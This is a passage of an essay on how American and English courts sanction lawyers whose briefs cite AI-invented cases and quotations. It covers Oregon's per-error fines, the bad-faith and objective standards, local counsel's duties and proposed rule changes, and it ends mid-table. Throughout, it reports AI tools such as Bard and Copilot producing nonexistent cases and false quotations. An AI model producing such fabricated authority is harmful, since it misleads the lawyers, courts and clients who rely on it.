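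Asking a second tool to confirm the first one's citations is no defence. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission*, reprinted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026), a lawyer's staff had copied citations from a page they found with an ordinary search engine. The lawyer told the Oregon Court of Appeals that Google's AI, if asked, would confirm that many of the invented cases were real. The judges treated relying on a computer's draft the same as relying on an associate's, because the signer certifies the citations in both.

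### Oregon's price per error

The same court has gone further than most by setting a scale of fines. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025), a lawyer filed a brief that cited two fabricated cases and attributed a fabricated statement of law to a real one. The judges fined him $2,000, at $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. They had compared fines elsewhere, which ranged from $1,000 in Illinois and Utah to $10,000 in California's *Noland v. Land of the Free*, and thought their own amounts reasonable, at least for what appeared to be a lawyer's first offence.

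Suppose a brief cites three nonexistent cases, one with an invented quotation. It also attributes invented quotations to two real cases and cites another real case for a point that does not appear in it.

| Error | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 3 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Invented quotation | 3 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| False statement of law attributed to a real case | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
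| **Whole brief** | **7** | | **$5,500** |

A nonexistent case with an invented quotation counts as two errors and costs $1,500, with $500 for the case and $1,000 for the quotation. The judges counted this way in *Doiban*, where some of the invented quotations came from invented cases. The total is nearly double the $3,000 median in Vaquill's count of American lawyers' penalties. The judges did not explain why a false quotation costs twice as much as a false case, but the ratio makes some sense, because a nonexistent case is the easiest of these errors to detect and a misdescribed one the hardest.

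Oregon's judges do not apply their schedule of fines mechanically. *Doiban* involved at least 15 fabricated citations and nine invented quotations, which comes to $16,500 before counting the misdescribed cases, but the judges capped the fine at $10,000. The lawyer had answered their order to show cause before *Ringo* was published, explained in detail how the errors got in, and introduced new checking procedures at his office. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), instead of a fine, they ordered the lawyers to pay the other side's fees of $8,044.25, for about 23 hours of work, because the money would go to the person harmed. The schedule would have produced a fine of at least $6,000, since the brief cited six of its nine cases for quotations that did not exist or for law that the cases could not plausibly support. In May 2026 the judges fined another litigant only $500, though her brief cited several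 fabricated cases.

The formula has nevertheless spread. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), on the Washington State Bar's blog NWSidebar, reports that a federal court in Oregon used it to fine a lawyer $15,500. The judge also permanently dismissed the clients' claims, on evidence that one client had taken part.

### What the judge does not have to ask

In *Mata*, Judge Castel had to decide what each lawyer had known before he could fine anyone. In *Ringo*, the Oregon judges could fine the lawyer without deciding what he had known. He apologised without clearly explaining what had happened and never directly admitted using AI. The judges thought he probably had, counted the errors and set the fine. A short inquiry is worth having because, as they pointed out, every hour spent on a false citation is taken from somebody else's case.

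Strict responsibility also removes the incentive to stay ignorant that lawyers would have if courts punished only those who understood the risk. In *Ledoux v. Outliers* (July 2026), a lawyer blamed dozens of inaccurate citations on her unfamiliarity with two well-known consumer AI tools. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) reports that the judge in Washington state was unimpressed, noting that the lawyer had done little to correct the errors after opposing counsel raised them.

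Oregon's penalty schedule also lets a lawyer who has left seven citations unread estimate in advance roughly what the penalty might be. Lawyers can't do this where judges decide each penalty from scratch, though Oregon's departures from its schedule make the estimate less certain.

### The signer who did not draft

These arguments are easiest to accept when the signer also used the chatbot, and harder to accept when a lawyer signed somebody else's work. In the Northern District of Mississippi's *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), one lawyer on each side had signed somebody else's work.

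Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city of Aberdeen over legal fees. Each side had a lead lawyer from another state who had filed briefs citing cases invented by AI tools, without checking them. Out-of-state lawyers can appear in that court only alongside a resident lawyer, known as local counsel, who also signs the papers. Withers's local counsel, Shauncey Ridgeway, had discussed the substance of the drafts with the lead lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, but had not looked up the citations. The city's local counsel, Mark McClinton, did not know the motions were being filed. He had let the lead lawyer, Kathryn Williams, add his signature to earlier papers he had not read, and she assumed she still had his permission. Neither Ridgeway nor McClinton used AI or knew that their colleagues did.

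Judge Sharion Aycock found that all four had broken Rule 11, quoting another court's view that the duty is "absolute" and that a lawyer cannot delegate it to co-counsel. She then spent about ten pages on what each lawyer had known, and found that the two drafters had acted in bad faith. Wilson said she had not known what a hallucinated case was, but the judge did not believe her. Two months after apologising at the hearing, Wilson filed more invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Williams had used software that she apparently knew did not cover Mississippi, and had ignored her own firm's rule about verifying its output. Williams also stressed that her statements of the law were correct even if the cases were not. Judge Aycock gave her no credit for that. She agreed with an Alabama judge who had called the same defence a "stroke of pure luck" and warned that a lighter sanction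 for it would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of their conclusions.

The judge found that the local lawyers had been negligent and careless but not dishonest. Wilson paid $2,500 and Williams $3,500, and the judge barred both from her court for two years. Ridgeway and McClinton paid $1,000 each and lost the case, and the judge referred all four to their state bars.

The judge was strict in finding a violation but graded the penalties by fault. Yet the two local lawyers received the same penalty, though Ridgeway had at least discussed the drafts and afterwards checked every citation her side had filed. Among lawyers who signed without checking, the degree of carelessness seems to have made little difference to the penalty.

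### Whether any court is truly strict

For fabricated cases, strict responsibility and negligence lead to nearly the same result, because the fake citation is itself proof of carelessness. Judges can therefore call the duty absolute while applying a rule that requires only a reasonable inquiry, and the label has mattered little in practice.

Judges have mostly declined to apply strict responsibility where it could lead to a different result from a fault standard. In *Gharavi v. Google* the false citation came from a research service, and the judge sanctioned nobody. The Ninth Circuit judges said that not every typographical error breaks the rules, and left open how they would treat a quotation that a lawyer had plausibly attached to the wrong case while rearranging sentences. Oregon's *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* requires anyone using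 AI to confirm that every case exists and every quotation is genuine. For a paraphrase of a real case, however, it requires only that the reading be "objectively reasonable". Judges also sometimes excuse false citations. Perez (2026), in *Calif. Atty Avoids Sanctions For Filing Bogus Citations With AI*, reports a civil rights case in which the lawyer received no penalty.

The exception is the signer who relied on a colleague, for whom the rule does make a difference. In the Kansas patent case, *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the local lawyer, David Cooper, received the briefs on the day they were due, read them in full and saw nothing wrong. He relied on the drafters, one of whom, Sandeep Seth, had 30 years' experience of patent law and no history of misconduct. Outside court, trusting a specialist with that record would often count as reasonable care. The judge held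 that it could not here, because Cooper had delegated a duty that no signer can delegate. Two senior lawyers at another firm had signed without opening the briefs. She pointed out that they could easily have avoided the risk, because "they did not have to sign the documents."

### Juniors, local counsel and clients

The rule can look unfair to people with little power to refuse. Michael Doell, the junior lawyer in *Lexos*, wrote parts of one brief without AI. He made only small edits to Seth's sections, since nobody expected him to second-guess someone with decades more experience. Because he had signed the brief, the judge found that he too had broken Rule 11. But she called his position untenable, imposed no further sanction on him, and fined the two senior lawyers at his firm. Other judges also emphasize senior lawyers' responsibility. In *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (2026), a federal magistrate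 judge in California stressed that senior lawyers owe a duty to their employees, as well as to clients and the court, to supervise their work.

A judge can penalize the right person without controlling what the firm does next. In a case decided in January 2026 in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer admitted that she had been wrong to rely on her firm's work and fired its junior attorney. Strict responsibility protects a junior attorney who does not sign the filing from court sanctions, but not from being fired. The judge's discretion over the sanction reduced the unfairness to Doell, but the finding against him still stands in a published order.

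Local counsel have a weaker complaint. The court lets out-of-state lawyers appear because a resident lawyer vouches for them, and a signature from someone who has checked nothing gives the judge no assurance. The local rule in Kansas requires resident lawyers to take a meaningful part in the case. Checking does add to the cost. Cooper's firm is writing a policy that will require its lawyers to check every citation independently when they act as local counsel, and clients will presumably pay for the second reading.

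Clients can lose more than that. Judge Aycock cancelled the trial in *Withers* and removed every lawyer on both sides, giving Withers and the city 60 days to find new ones. She acknowledged the hardship but decided that the seriousness of the misconduct outweighed it. This seems to me the hardest part of her order to defend, since fines and bar referrals would have punished the lawyers without stopping the lawsuit. The Oregon judges were more careful about this in *Honl*. They refused to dismiss the appeal because nothing suggested that the client had encouraged the false citations.

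### Overcaution

Lawyers who are held responsible for every error may stop using AI, even where it would save their clients money. Several have said they will. Seth promised never again to use it to find case law, and the lawyer in *Honl* made a similar promise.

The judge in *Lexos* told Seth that his promise was insufficient. His violation was using a tool he did not understand and failing to check its output, and a ban would address neither. She had reason to doubt bans. Doell's firm in *Lexos* and the firm in *LNU* both had one, and the lawyer in *Doiban* had a policy against using AI for research or drafting, yet lawyers in all three cases signed briefs containing invented law. In *Lexos*, this happened because the ban did not bind co-counsel from another firm. If a court ignores the source of an error, a lawyer gets no credit for a ban and so gains nothing by adopting one instead of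 checking.

Oregon's judges have made this message less clear. They require sanctioned lawyers who file a replacement brief to certify that they did not use generative AI to draft it. In *Honl* they added that generating a brief with AI and then merely cite-checking it "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law". An Oregon lawyer could reasonably conclude that even an error-free brief might get them into trouble if it was AI-drafted, and that it is safer not to use AI.

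## The case for punishing only careless or dishonest lawyers

Fear of making lawyers too cautious is also one of the main reasons some judges refuse to punish honest mistakes. These judges ask what the lawyer knew and how careful the lawyer was, and they impose a sanction only if they find real fault.

Supporters of this view disagree about how much fault is enough. The most protective version requires a judge to find bad faith, so a lawyer who sincerely believed that the cases were real is not sanctioned, however little they did to check. A less protective version reserves sanctions for conduct serious enough to resemble contempt of court, which means defying or obstructing the court. The least protective version requires only carelessness, and it differs from strict responsibility mainly in letting each signer try to show that they personally took reasonable care.

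### One rule, three readings

In the United States, judges usually raise false citations themselves, without waiting for the opponent to complain. The disagreement matters most in these cases because the rules committee likened them to contempt in 1993.

Most federal appeals courts, including the First, Third, Fifth, Sixth and Tenth Circuits, give that remark little weight. They ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the paper, no matter who raised the problem. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits hold that a judge acting alone may punish only conduct akin to contempt, but they have not settled what the lawyer must have known or intended. Only the Second Circuit requires subjective bad faith.

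### In re Pennie & Edmonds

The Second Circuit adopted its standard in 2003, in a trademark dispute over pasta sauce. The defendants said they had used their label since 1993, and produced a label and a printer's invoice as proof. But the label's bar code did not exist before 1998, and the invoice's telephone area code did not exist in 1993. The defendants then hired a new law firm, Pennie & Edmonds, which questioned one of them, Frank Brija. He blamed an innocent mix-up. The firm learned from the printer's lawyer that the printer would deny having done any business with the defendants in that period. The lawyers questioned Brija again, he stuck to his story, and they filed his sworn statement.

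The trial judge thought that no reasonable lawyer could have believed Brija. He accepted that the firm had believed Brija, but sanctioned it anyway, ordering it to send his opinion to all its lawyers.

Two of the three appeals judges cancelled the sanction. Newman (2003), writing for them in *In Re Pennie & Edmonds LLP*, relied partly on fairness. A lawyer who faces an opponent's motion has 21 days to withdraw the paper, and in exchange Rule 11 holds that lawyer to an objective standard. Pennie & Edmonds had no such chance, because the judge raised the issue only when he decided the case. Newman also worried that lawyers who fear a judge will later find their belief unreasonable may hold back evidence that deserves a hearing. He preferred to let doubtful evidence in and have the other side test it by cross-examination.

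The third judge, Stefan Underhill, was a trial judge sitting with the appeals court for the case. He argued that Rule 11 contains a single standard, and that its separate provisions for sanctions sought by a party and those begun by a judge change only the procedure. He read the committee's remark about contempt as "predictive, not restrictive", a guess about when judges would choose to act. The committee had dropped the bad-faith requirement in 1983 and never said it was restoring it. He thought the committee had created the safe harbour to spare judges a flood of petty motions, so its absence when a judge acts alone did not justify giving lawyers more protection. He also warned that lawyers would investigate less if ignorance could excuse them.

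Underhill's argument about the text is more convincing. If the remark was a prediction, it was a poor one for AI cases, where courts now usually proceed by order to show cause. Newman's worry about chilling is reasonable for evidence like Brija's, which might have turned out to be true, but no client suffers when a lawyer is deterred from citing a nonexistent case. The worry carries more weight for misrepresentations of real decisions, because a sceptical judge may mistake a bold reading for a false one.

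Newman also limited the ruling to orders issued too late for the lawyer to withdraw the paper, and left open what standard applies earlier in a case. Many fake citations come to light while the judge is still considering the motion, when the lawyer can still withdraw them. Trial judges have nevertheless applied the bad-faith standard in these cases. They can point to *Muhammad v. Walmart*, a 2013 decision in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit followed *Pennie*. The lawyer in that case had told a trial judge that her client had clearly made a claim of gender discrimination, when he had not.

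### United States v. Cohen

Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's personal lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to tax evasion, lying to banks and to Congress, and campaign finance offences. After his release from prison, he asked the court several times to end his supervision early. His lawyer David Schwartz (not the Steven Schwartz of *Mata*) filed the fourth request in November 2023, citing three appeals decisions that did not exist.

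Cohen had shown a draft to another lawyer, E. Danya Perry, who suggested adding a few cases in which judges had granted such requests. Cohen got three from Google's chatbot Bard, which he thought was a very powerful search engine, and emailed them to Schwartz with summaries. Schwartz assumed they came from Perry, whose reputation he trusted, and did not look them up. He later said he would have checked them if he had known they came from Cohen. The prosecutors opposed the request without noticing that the cases were fake. Perry, who by then represented Cohen in the case, told the court in a footnote that she could not verify them.

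The judge ordered Schwartz to explain himself, and in March 2024 sanctioned nobody. Furman (2024), in *United States of America v. Michael Cohen*, considered Rule 11 (by analogy, since it covers only civil cases), Section 1927 and the court's inherent power, and concluded that all three required bad faith. He called the citations "embarrassing and certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent", but he believed Schwartz's account. Perry argued that even a quick read should have made Schwartz suspicious. Furman replied that this would show extreme carelessness at most, and that the prosecutors had presumably read the same citations and missed the problem too. The fake cases also supported a point that nobody disputed, and Perry had found plenty of real cases that supported it.

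Furman cleared Cohen as well. As a client, Cohen was entitled to rely on his lawyer, and it would have been irrational for him to supply cases he knew were fake when Schwartz was likely to check them.

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were at first careless in much the same way, but they had more than two months of warnings before they told the truth. David Schwartz first heard of the problem from the judge's order. Perry had not warned him before she told the court, and he said he would have withdrawn the citations at once if she had. His case fits Newman's concern about lawyers who have no chance to correct themselves.

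It also shows the weakness of a bad-faith rule. If Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, failed to find it and filed anyway, he would have had the kind of suspicion that courts treat as knowledge, so he was safer not looking. In *Mata*, Judge Castel partly avoided this result by treating LoDuca's signing without checking as bad faith, because LoDuca had reason to doubt his colleague. Furman, in the same federal district and under the same standard, treated a similar failure to check as mere negligence because Schwartz trusted the person he thought had found the cases.

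### The same mistake before other judges

In a circuit with an objective standard, Furman's finding of negligence would have been enough to establish a violation, and Schwartz would probably have paid a small fine. In *Nora v. M & A Transport*, a federal judge in Louisiana sanctioned a lawyer who had also cited three nonexistent cases. According to Rodriguez, the penalty was $1,000, training and a referral for discipline. Under Oregon's schedule, the penalty for three nonexistent cases would be at least $1,500.

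Schwartz might have avoided sanctions in the Fourth Circuit. In *Iovino v. Michael Stapleton Associates*, a Virginia case, Judge Cullen found two nonexistent cases and two invented quotations in a brief. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) reported that he called the lawyers' silence about them "deafening" and stressed that lawyers are responsible for fabricated cases even when the misuse of AI is unintentional. But after a hearing, he found *Cohen* instructive, saw nothing to suggest that the lawyers had meant to mislead him, and imposed no sanction.

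The 50 federal cases that Rodriguez collected allow a rough comparison of the three standards.

| Courts | What a judge acting alone must find | Cases | No sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit | Subjective bad faith | 8 | 2 |
| Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | Conduct akin to contempt | 18 | 2 |
| All others | In most, an unreasonable inquiry | 24 | 1 |

Rodriguez left out cases that ended in a warning, so the number of lawyers who escaped a sanction is higher everywhere. The bad-faith standard seems to protect some lawyers, though eight cases are too few to be sure. But under the contempt standard, judges in the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits imposed sanctions in 16 of 17 cases, perhaps because they consider citing invented law serious enough to meet it.

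Protection is uneven even within the Second Circuit. In June 2025 David Stich, a Connecticut lawyer who practises alone, filed papers with AI-generated errors in two wage lawsuits against the same restaurant, before two judges. Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'* (2025) describes his hearing before one of them, Janet Hall. He said that he had used Descrybe.ai, a legal research tool, for the first time, and had trusted it because he recognised several of the cases it cited. The company denies that its product could have invented any cases. Hall said that she might need an "eye-catching sanction" to stop such filings. In her *Sanctions Order* she found that Stich had "abdicated his responsibilities under Rule 11" and fined him $500, although he had believed in his citations much as Schwartz had.

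The other judge was Underhill, who had dissented in *Pennie*. Law360's *Conn. Atty Sanctioned For Another Case Of AI Misuse* (2026) reports that Underhill gave Stich credit for promising to stop using generative AI, and ordered him to complete three hours of training and give a public account of what he had learned. Underhill used the court's inherent power and held that he did not need to find bad faith. He relied on *United States v. Seltzer*, an older Second Circuit case about a lawyer who came back late to a court session. The appeals judges there allowed a sanction for mere negligence because punctuality is a duty to the court and not part of representing a client. In *Pennie*, Newman had confined *Seltzer* to conduct of that kind. Citing cases in a brief is much closer to representing a client than arriving on time is, so another panel might not accept Underhill's reading.

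A bad-faith standard does catch people whose explanations prove misleading. In *Andre v. Warden* (2025), a case in federal district court in Connecticut, a self-represented man filed papers so polished that the judge suspected a lawyer had written them and ordered him to state, under penalty of perjury, who did. He answered that a typing service had given him clerical help. He later admitted at a hearing that he had relied heavily on AI tools and asked friends to have AI draft motions. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the judge found subjective bad faith.

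### Proportion, and the lawyer who signed late

A public finding that a lawyer broke the rules is already a heavy penalty. A lawyer who once trusted the wrong colleague and is ashamed of it may need no further deterrent. This argument is most appealing for lawyers who signed work someone else had drafted.

In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware accepted something like this argument. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, three lawyers had filed a brief containing authorities that AI had invented. The judge found that all three had violated the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway. Either his smaller part in the errors or his readiness to accept blame could explain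 why he was not fined. The judge in *Lexos*, however, sanctioned David Cooper, a local lawyer in much the same position.

Other judges have taken a middle position. In the Florida case *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras* (2025), a response cited one invented case. The out-of-state lawyer, who had never used AI for legal work before, and the local counsel who filed the response both admitted that they had not checked the citation. Rodriguez records fines totalling $1,500 for the two of them, compulsory training, and $5,000 in fees agreed with the other side. In a case in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the local counsel had sworn to remain responsible for the filings of a New York lawyer, Yen-Yi Anderson, and the two submitted at least eight false citations. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that the judge ordered Anderson to pay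 $4,000 to a legal aid provider. The local lawyer only had to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group.

Since 1993, judges have been free to find a violation and impose no sanction, so they can reach proportionate results without requiring bad faith. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware and Pennsylvania, expressly rejects a bad-faith requirement. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* (2026), a Delaware case, a patent lawyer used AI to draft a brief and overlooked a one-page section that misstated his own client's position. Judge Choe-Groves noted that the opponents had wasted time answering it, but declined to sanction him, partly because he had reported the errors quickly.

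This flexibility means lawyers cannot predict what a judge will do. Honest lawyers are more secure under a bad-faith rule, because a judge who believes them has no power to fine them, even if they read nothing before filing.

### The English thresholds

English judges match each consequence to a level of fault. The High Court set out the levels in June 2025 in *Ayinde v. Haringey*, which it heard together with *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank*.

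A careless lawyer can lose money through a "wasted costs" order, which a judge can make if the lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused unnecessary expense and the order is just in the circumstances. Carelessness can also lead to a referral to the regulator, and the judges warned that a public rebuke alone would rarely be enough for a lawyer who put fake material before a court. A judge can imprison a lawyer for contempt only if the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. Judges can refer the worst cases, those of deliberate deception, to the police.

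The facts of *Al-Haroun* resembled those of *Cohen*. A client claiming £89.4 million had done his own legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The judges found no grounds for contempt proceedings because the solicitor had not known that the cases were false, but they referred him to his regulator. An English judge would probably have treated David Schwartz the same way.

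In *Ayinde*, a very junior barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a housing dispute with a London council and denied using AI. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each in wasted costs. The High Court judges reasoned that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or lied about using AI, and that either would be contempt. But they chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because of her inexperience and unanswered questions about her supervision, and referred her to her regulator instead.

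Later decisions have followed the same approach. In August 2025, in *MS (Bangladesh)*, immigration judges of the Upper Tribunal referred a barrister to his regulator after he cited a Court of Appeal decision that ChatGPT had made up. They said that contempt proceedings or a police investigation may be appropriate where there is evidence of deliberate deception.

The English approach avoids the main defect of the Second Circuit's rule. A lawyer who never checks can still face consequences, even if sincere, while a careless lawyer does not face the penalties for dishonesty. But the approach depends on a regulator willing to investigate the referrals it receives.

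### Rodriguez's four amendments

Rodriguez thinks American judges should stop asking whether a lawyer sincerely believed a fake case was real. In his view, *Cohen* brings back a version of the "empty-head pure-heart" excuse that the rules committee tried to abolish. He proposes four changes.

He proposes that the committee define a reasonable inquiry for AI output in guidance rather than in the rule's text. At a minimum, lawyers would have to confirm that every authority exists and supports the point, and review any AI-generated argument for logic, clarity and merit. They could not delegate this work to another person or to a machine. By that definition, David Schwartz did not make a reasonable inquiry, regardless of who he thought had found the cases.

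A new sentence in Rule 11 would then apply the same objective standard whether a judge or an opponent raised the problem. This would overturn *Pennie*, and the remark about contempt would no longer affect the standard.

Rodriguez would also end the 21-day wait for motions about "non-existent legal authorities". The party filing the motion would have to attach a sworn statement describing the efforts made to find them. Withdrawing the filing that cited them would no longer prevent a sanction, though the judge could take it into account. Rodriguez gives the example of an imaginary lawyer, Hillary, who discovers that her opponent Hal has cited fake cases. She may have a professional duty to report him, yet she must wait 21 days before she can file a sanctions motion. If Hal withdraws the citations in time, he has little reason to check his next brief.

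Finally, Rodriguez would lift the ban on fee awards when judges act on their own. Some judges already make similar awards. In *Seither & Cherry Quad Cities v. Oakland Automation*, a Michigan judge acknowledged that penalties should ordinarily go to the court, but awarded $1,485 to the other side because it had suffered the harm. Rodriguez would also require a sanction to be "tailored to" what deters rather than "limited to" it, which seems to invite larger sums.

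Together, the amendments would undo the trade that Newman described. Rodriguez would keep the objective standard, extend it to sanctions that judges impose on their own initiative, and remove the 21-day period for correcting errors. A lawyer who made one innocent mistake could owe an opponent's fees without having had a protected chance to fix it. Rodriguez answers that zealous advocacy never requires fake law, and that judges could still reward prompt correction.

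His answer works well for fabricated cases, but he is inconsistent about what else the change would cover. His explanatory note includes fictitious quotations and "other false representations of law", while the new text mentions only authorities that do not exist. Under that narrower wording, a lawyer who misdescribes a real case would keep the safe harbour. This is easier to defend because lawyers can honestly disagree about real cases, but the change would then not cover the many misrepresentations on Charlotin's list.

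### Gunder's doubts about Rule 11

Soon after *Mata*, law professor Jessica Gunder argued in *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (2024) that the rule was inadequate for dealing with AI-generated falsehoods. As Rodriguez summarises it, she pointed to the safe harbour, the procedural obstacles to sanctions, and the rule's exclusion of discovery. She also expected judges to punish fictitious AI output only when someone had knowingly made a false statement or been deliberately indifferent to obvious facts.

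That expectation has mostly proved wrong. Judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in 43 of Rodriguez's 50 cases, and many of the lawyers had simply failed to check. The safe harbour has mattered less than she feared, because judges have raised most of the problems themselves. In the Second Circuit, however, the standard Furman applied in *Cohen* is close to the one she predicted everywhere.

Her point about discovery has held up better. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case, lawyers defending a state prison official cited nonexistent cases in discovery motions. The judge could not use Rule 11, which excludes discovery motions, and relied on other powers to reprimand the lawyers and remove them from the case. By Furman's account, the main alternatives in New York, Section 1927 and inherent power, both require bad faith, so a lawyer there who carelessly cites invented cases in a discovery motion may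 face no court sanction. Rodriguez's redraft would leave that gap open because it keeps the exclusion.

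## The case for lighter penalties when lawyers admit the error

Judges assess what a lawyer did before filing, whether they hold signers strictly responsible or look for fault. Many think that what the lawyer does afterwards should count too. On this view, a lawyer who reports a false citation, explains where it came from and repairs the harm should receive a lighter penalty than one who hides it, even if both were equally careless at the start. Judge Castel hinted at this in *Mata*. In 2026 two federal appeals courts said it explicitly, both times to lawyers who had already lost their chance at leniency.

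### LNU v. Blanche

Mike Sethi and William Rounds practised at an immigration firm in Orange County, California. Sethi signed an asylum brief that cited two nonexistent decisions, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The government's lawyers did not question the citations, and both sides asked the Ninth Circuit judges to decide the case without oral argument. If the judges had agreed, the fakes might never have come up. The judges refused, and Rounds found the fakes while preparing for the argument and told Sethi.

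Sethi then filed a motion to correct the brief, calling the two cases "typographical errors". He proposed replacing them with *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, real decisions with similar names but different volume and page numbers. The brief had cited "Lay" for a point about affidavits, and *Lai* does not mention affidavits, so he also asked to change that word to "corroboration". He overlooked a second passage that cited "Lay" about affidavits and left the brief's two invented quotations unchanged.

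At the hearing Rounds told the judges that the citations were "somewhat garbled", perhaps through copying and pasting. He denied three times that AI was involved, then conceded a few minutes later that it was "possible".

The judges looked at Sethi's other pending appeals and found five more citations to nonexistent cases in two briefs, one of them "Eduardo v. Garland" again. When ordered to explain, Sethi and Rounds apologised, accepted that AI was probably the source, and hired a licensed lawyer to read future drafts. But they maintained that they had honestly believed the error was a typing mistake, because their firm banned AI. The judges did not accept this. They could not see how a typing mistake could turn *Udo* into "Eduardo" with a different volume and page, and they inferred that the lawyers had picked the closest real names to cover up the source. They also held that candour includes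 admitting uncertainty, and that even if Rounds did not know AI had written the brief, he could not have ruled it out.

Sethi made things worse while the disciplinary case was open. In one of the other appeals, he filed a notice that replaced two invented cases with real ones but called each invention only an "error". The judges held that the notice did not correct his original false statement that the first case existed.

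The judges suspended both lawyers for six months and fined each of them $2,500. They also required the lawyers to send the order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, and to certify for two years whether they had used AI in their filings. The judges wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the motion to correct had disclosed the AI use and apologised, but they did not say how much lighter the sanctions might have been.

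### Fletcher v. Experian

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had reached a similar conclusion in February, in an appeal about sanctions. A trial judge had ordered the lawyer Shawn Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 in opponents' fees for suing without a proper investigation. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the firm, signed the reply brief challenging that order. The firm won the appeal, but the brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, according to Elrod (2026) in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Hersh credited the Supreme Court with a line it never wrote, "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices". She described an earlier decision as reversing a sanction that it had upheld, and she told the judges that nobody had served a formal Rule 11 motion when one of the opponents had.

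When the judges asked her to explain, Hersh said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges did not find this credible and sent her more questions. She then named Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia, FindLaw, Casetext and vLex. Google Scholar has no case summaries, and Casetext and vLex are AI products. The judges checked the summaries on the sites that publish them and found none of the false material. Hersh admitted using AI only when the judges asked her directly, and said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges concluded that AI had drafted most or all of the brief, and that she had probably used it on her first reply to them as well.

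The Fifth Circuit judges fined Hersh $2,500. Chief Judge Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed less if Hersh had accepted responsibility. The Fifth Circuit had earlier decided not to adopt a special rule for AI, so the judges relied on their general disciplinary powers and on an older case, *Jenkins v. Methodist Hospital*. Under *Jenkins*, a reprimand may be enough for a first offence if the lawyer did not act deliberately and has already apologised. A magistrate judge in Texas had already found Hersh's conduct in another case reckless in June 2025, but had not fined her because he trusted that she had learned the importance of diligence and candour.

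Hersh's evasions cannot have added much to the fine, which was only $2,500 in total. Under Oregon's schedule, the fabricated quotations alone would have led to a fine of about $16,000.

### Setting candid and evasive lawyers side by side

Two judges in the federal trial court in Oregon dealt with false citations within a month of each other and reached very different outcomes. In one case, David Bernstein, a senior associate at the law firm Buchalter, had researched a brief on Westlaw and then pasted parts of it into Microsoft Copilot to improve the writing. Copilot inserted two invented cases. Bernstein did not reread the result, and he had told nobody that he was using AI, which broke his firm's policy. He learned of the fakes from the judge's order to show cause. In Buchalter's *Response to Order to Show Cause by Plaintiff and Plaintiff's Counsel* (2025), he and the firm admitted the violation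 and said the client and the other lawyers were not at fault. They promised to write off the client's bill, pay any fees the citations had cost the opponent, and give $5,000 to a legal aid campaign, whether or not the judge ordered it. Simon (2025), in *Order Resolving Order to Show Cause*, said in one paragraph that he was satisfied and would impose no formal sanction.

A month later another judge in that district decided *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. According to NWSidebar, the plaintiffs' lawyers had cited 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations in three briefs over five months. When the fakes were discovered, the lawyers gave no explanation and offered to file a correction only if the defendants pursued sanctions. The judge noted the lead lawyer's "total lack of remorse" and awarded the defendants their fees, in addition to the $15,500 fine and the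 dismissal of the claims.

The $15,500 fine is exactly what Oregon's schedule of fines sets for 15 cases and eight quotations. The lead lawyer's attitude therefore did not increase the fine, though it may have affected the other sanctions. Under the same schedule, Bernstein's fine for two cases would have been $1,000. He received no formal sanction, but the donation he promised was alone five times that amount.

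In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a product liability suit, Rudwin Ayala of Morgan & Morgan asked his firm's in-house AI platform to add case law to some motions. Eight of the nine cases he cited did not exist. The opponents suggested on 29 January 2025 that AI had produced them, but the plaintiffs' lawyers did nothing until the judge ordered them to explain on 6 February. They withdrew the motions the next day, admitted everything three days after that, and paid the opponents' fees for answering the motions. Judge Kelly Rankin praised their honesty in his *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, 2025) and recommended the same steps to other lawyers. He contrasted their conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata* and of the lawyer in *United States v. Hayes*, who had called his fake citations an "inadvertent citation error".

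LawSites' *Federal Judge Sanctions Morgan & Morgan Attorneys for AI-Generated Fake Cases* (2025) reports that Ayala paid $3,000 and lost his permission to appear in the case, while the two lawyers who had signed without reading paid $1,000 each. The $5,000 total matches what Castel imposed on the *Mata* lawyers, who had misled him for more than two months. The lawyer in *Hayes* paid $1,500, half of Ayala's fine. Rankin had reasons to be stricter than Castel, since by 2025 the risk was well known and Ayala's firm had far better research tools than Schwartz's. Even so, Rankin's praise had little visible effect on the fines.

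| Case | False material | What the lawyers did | Outcome |
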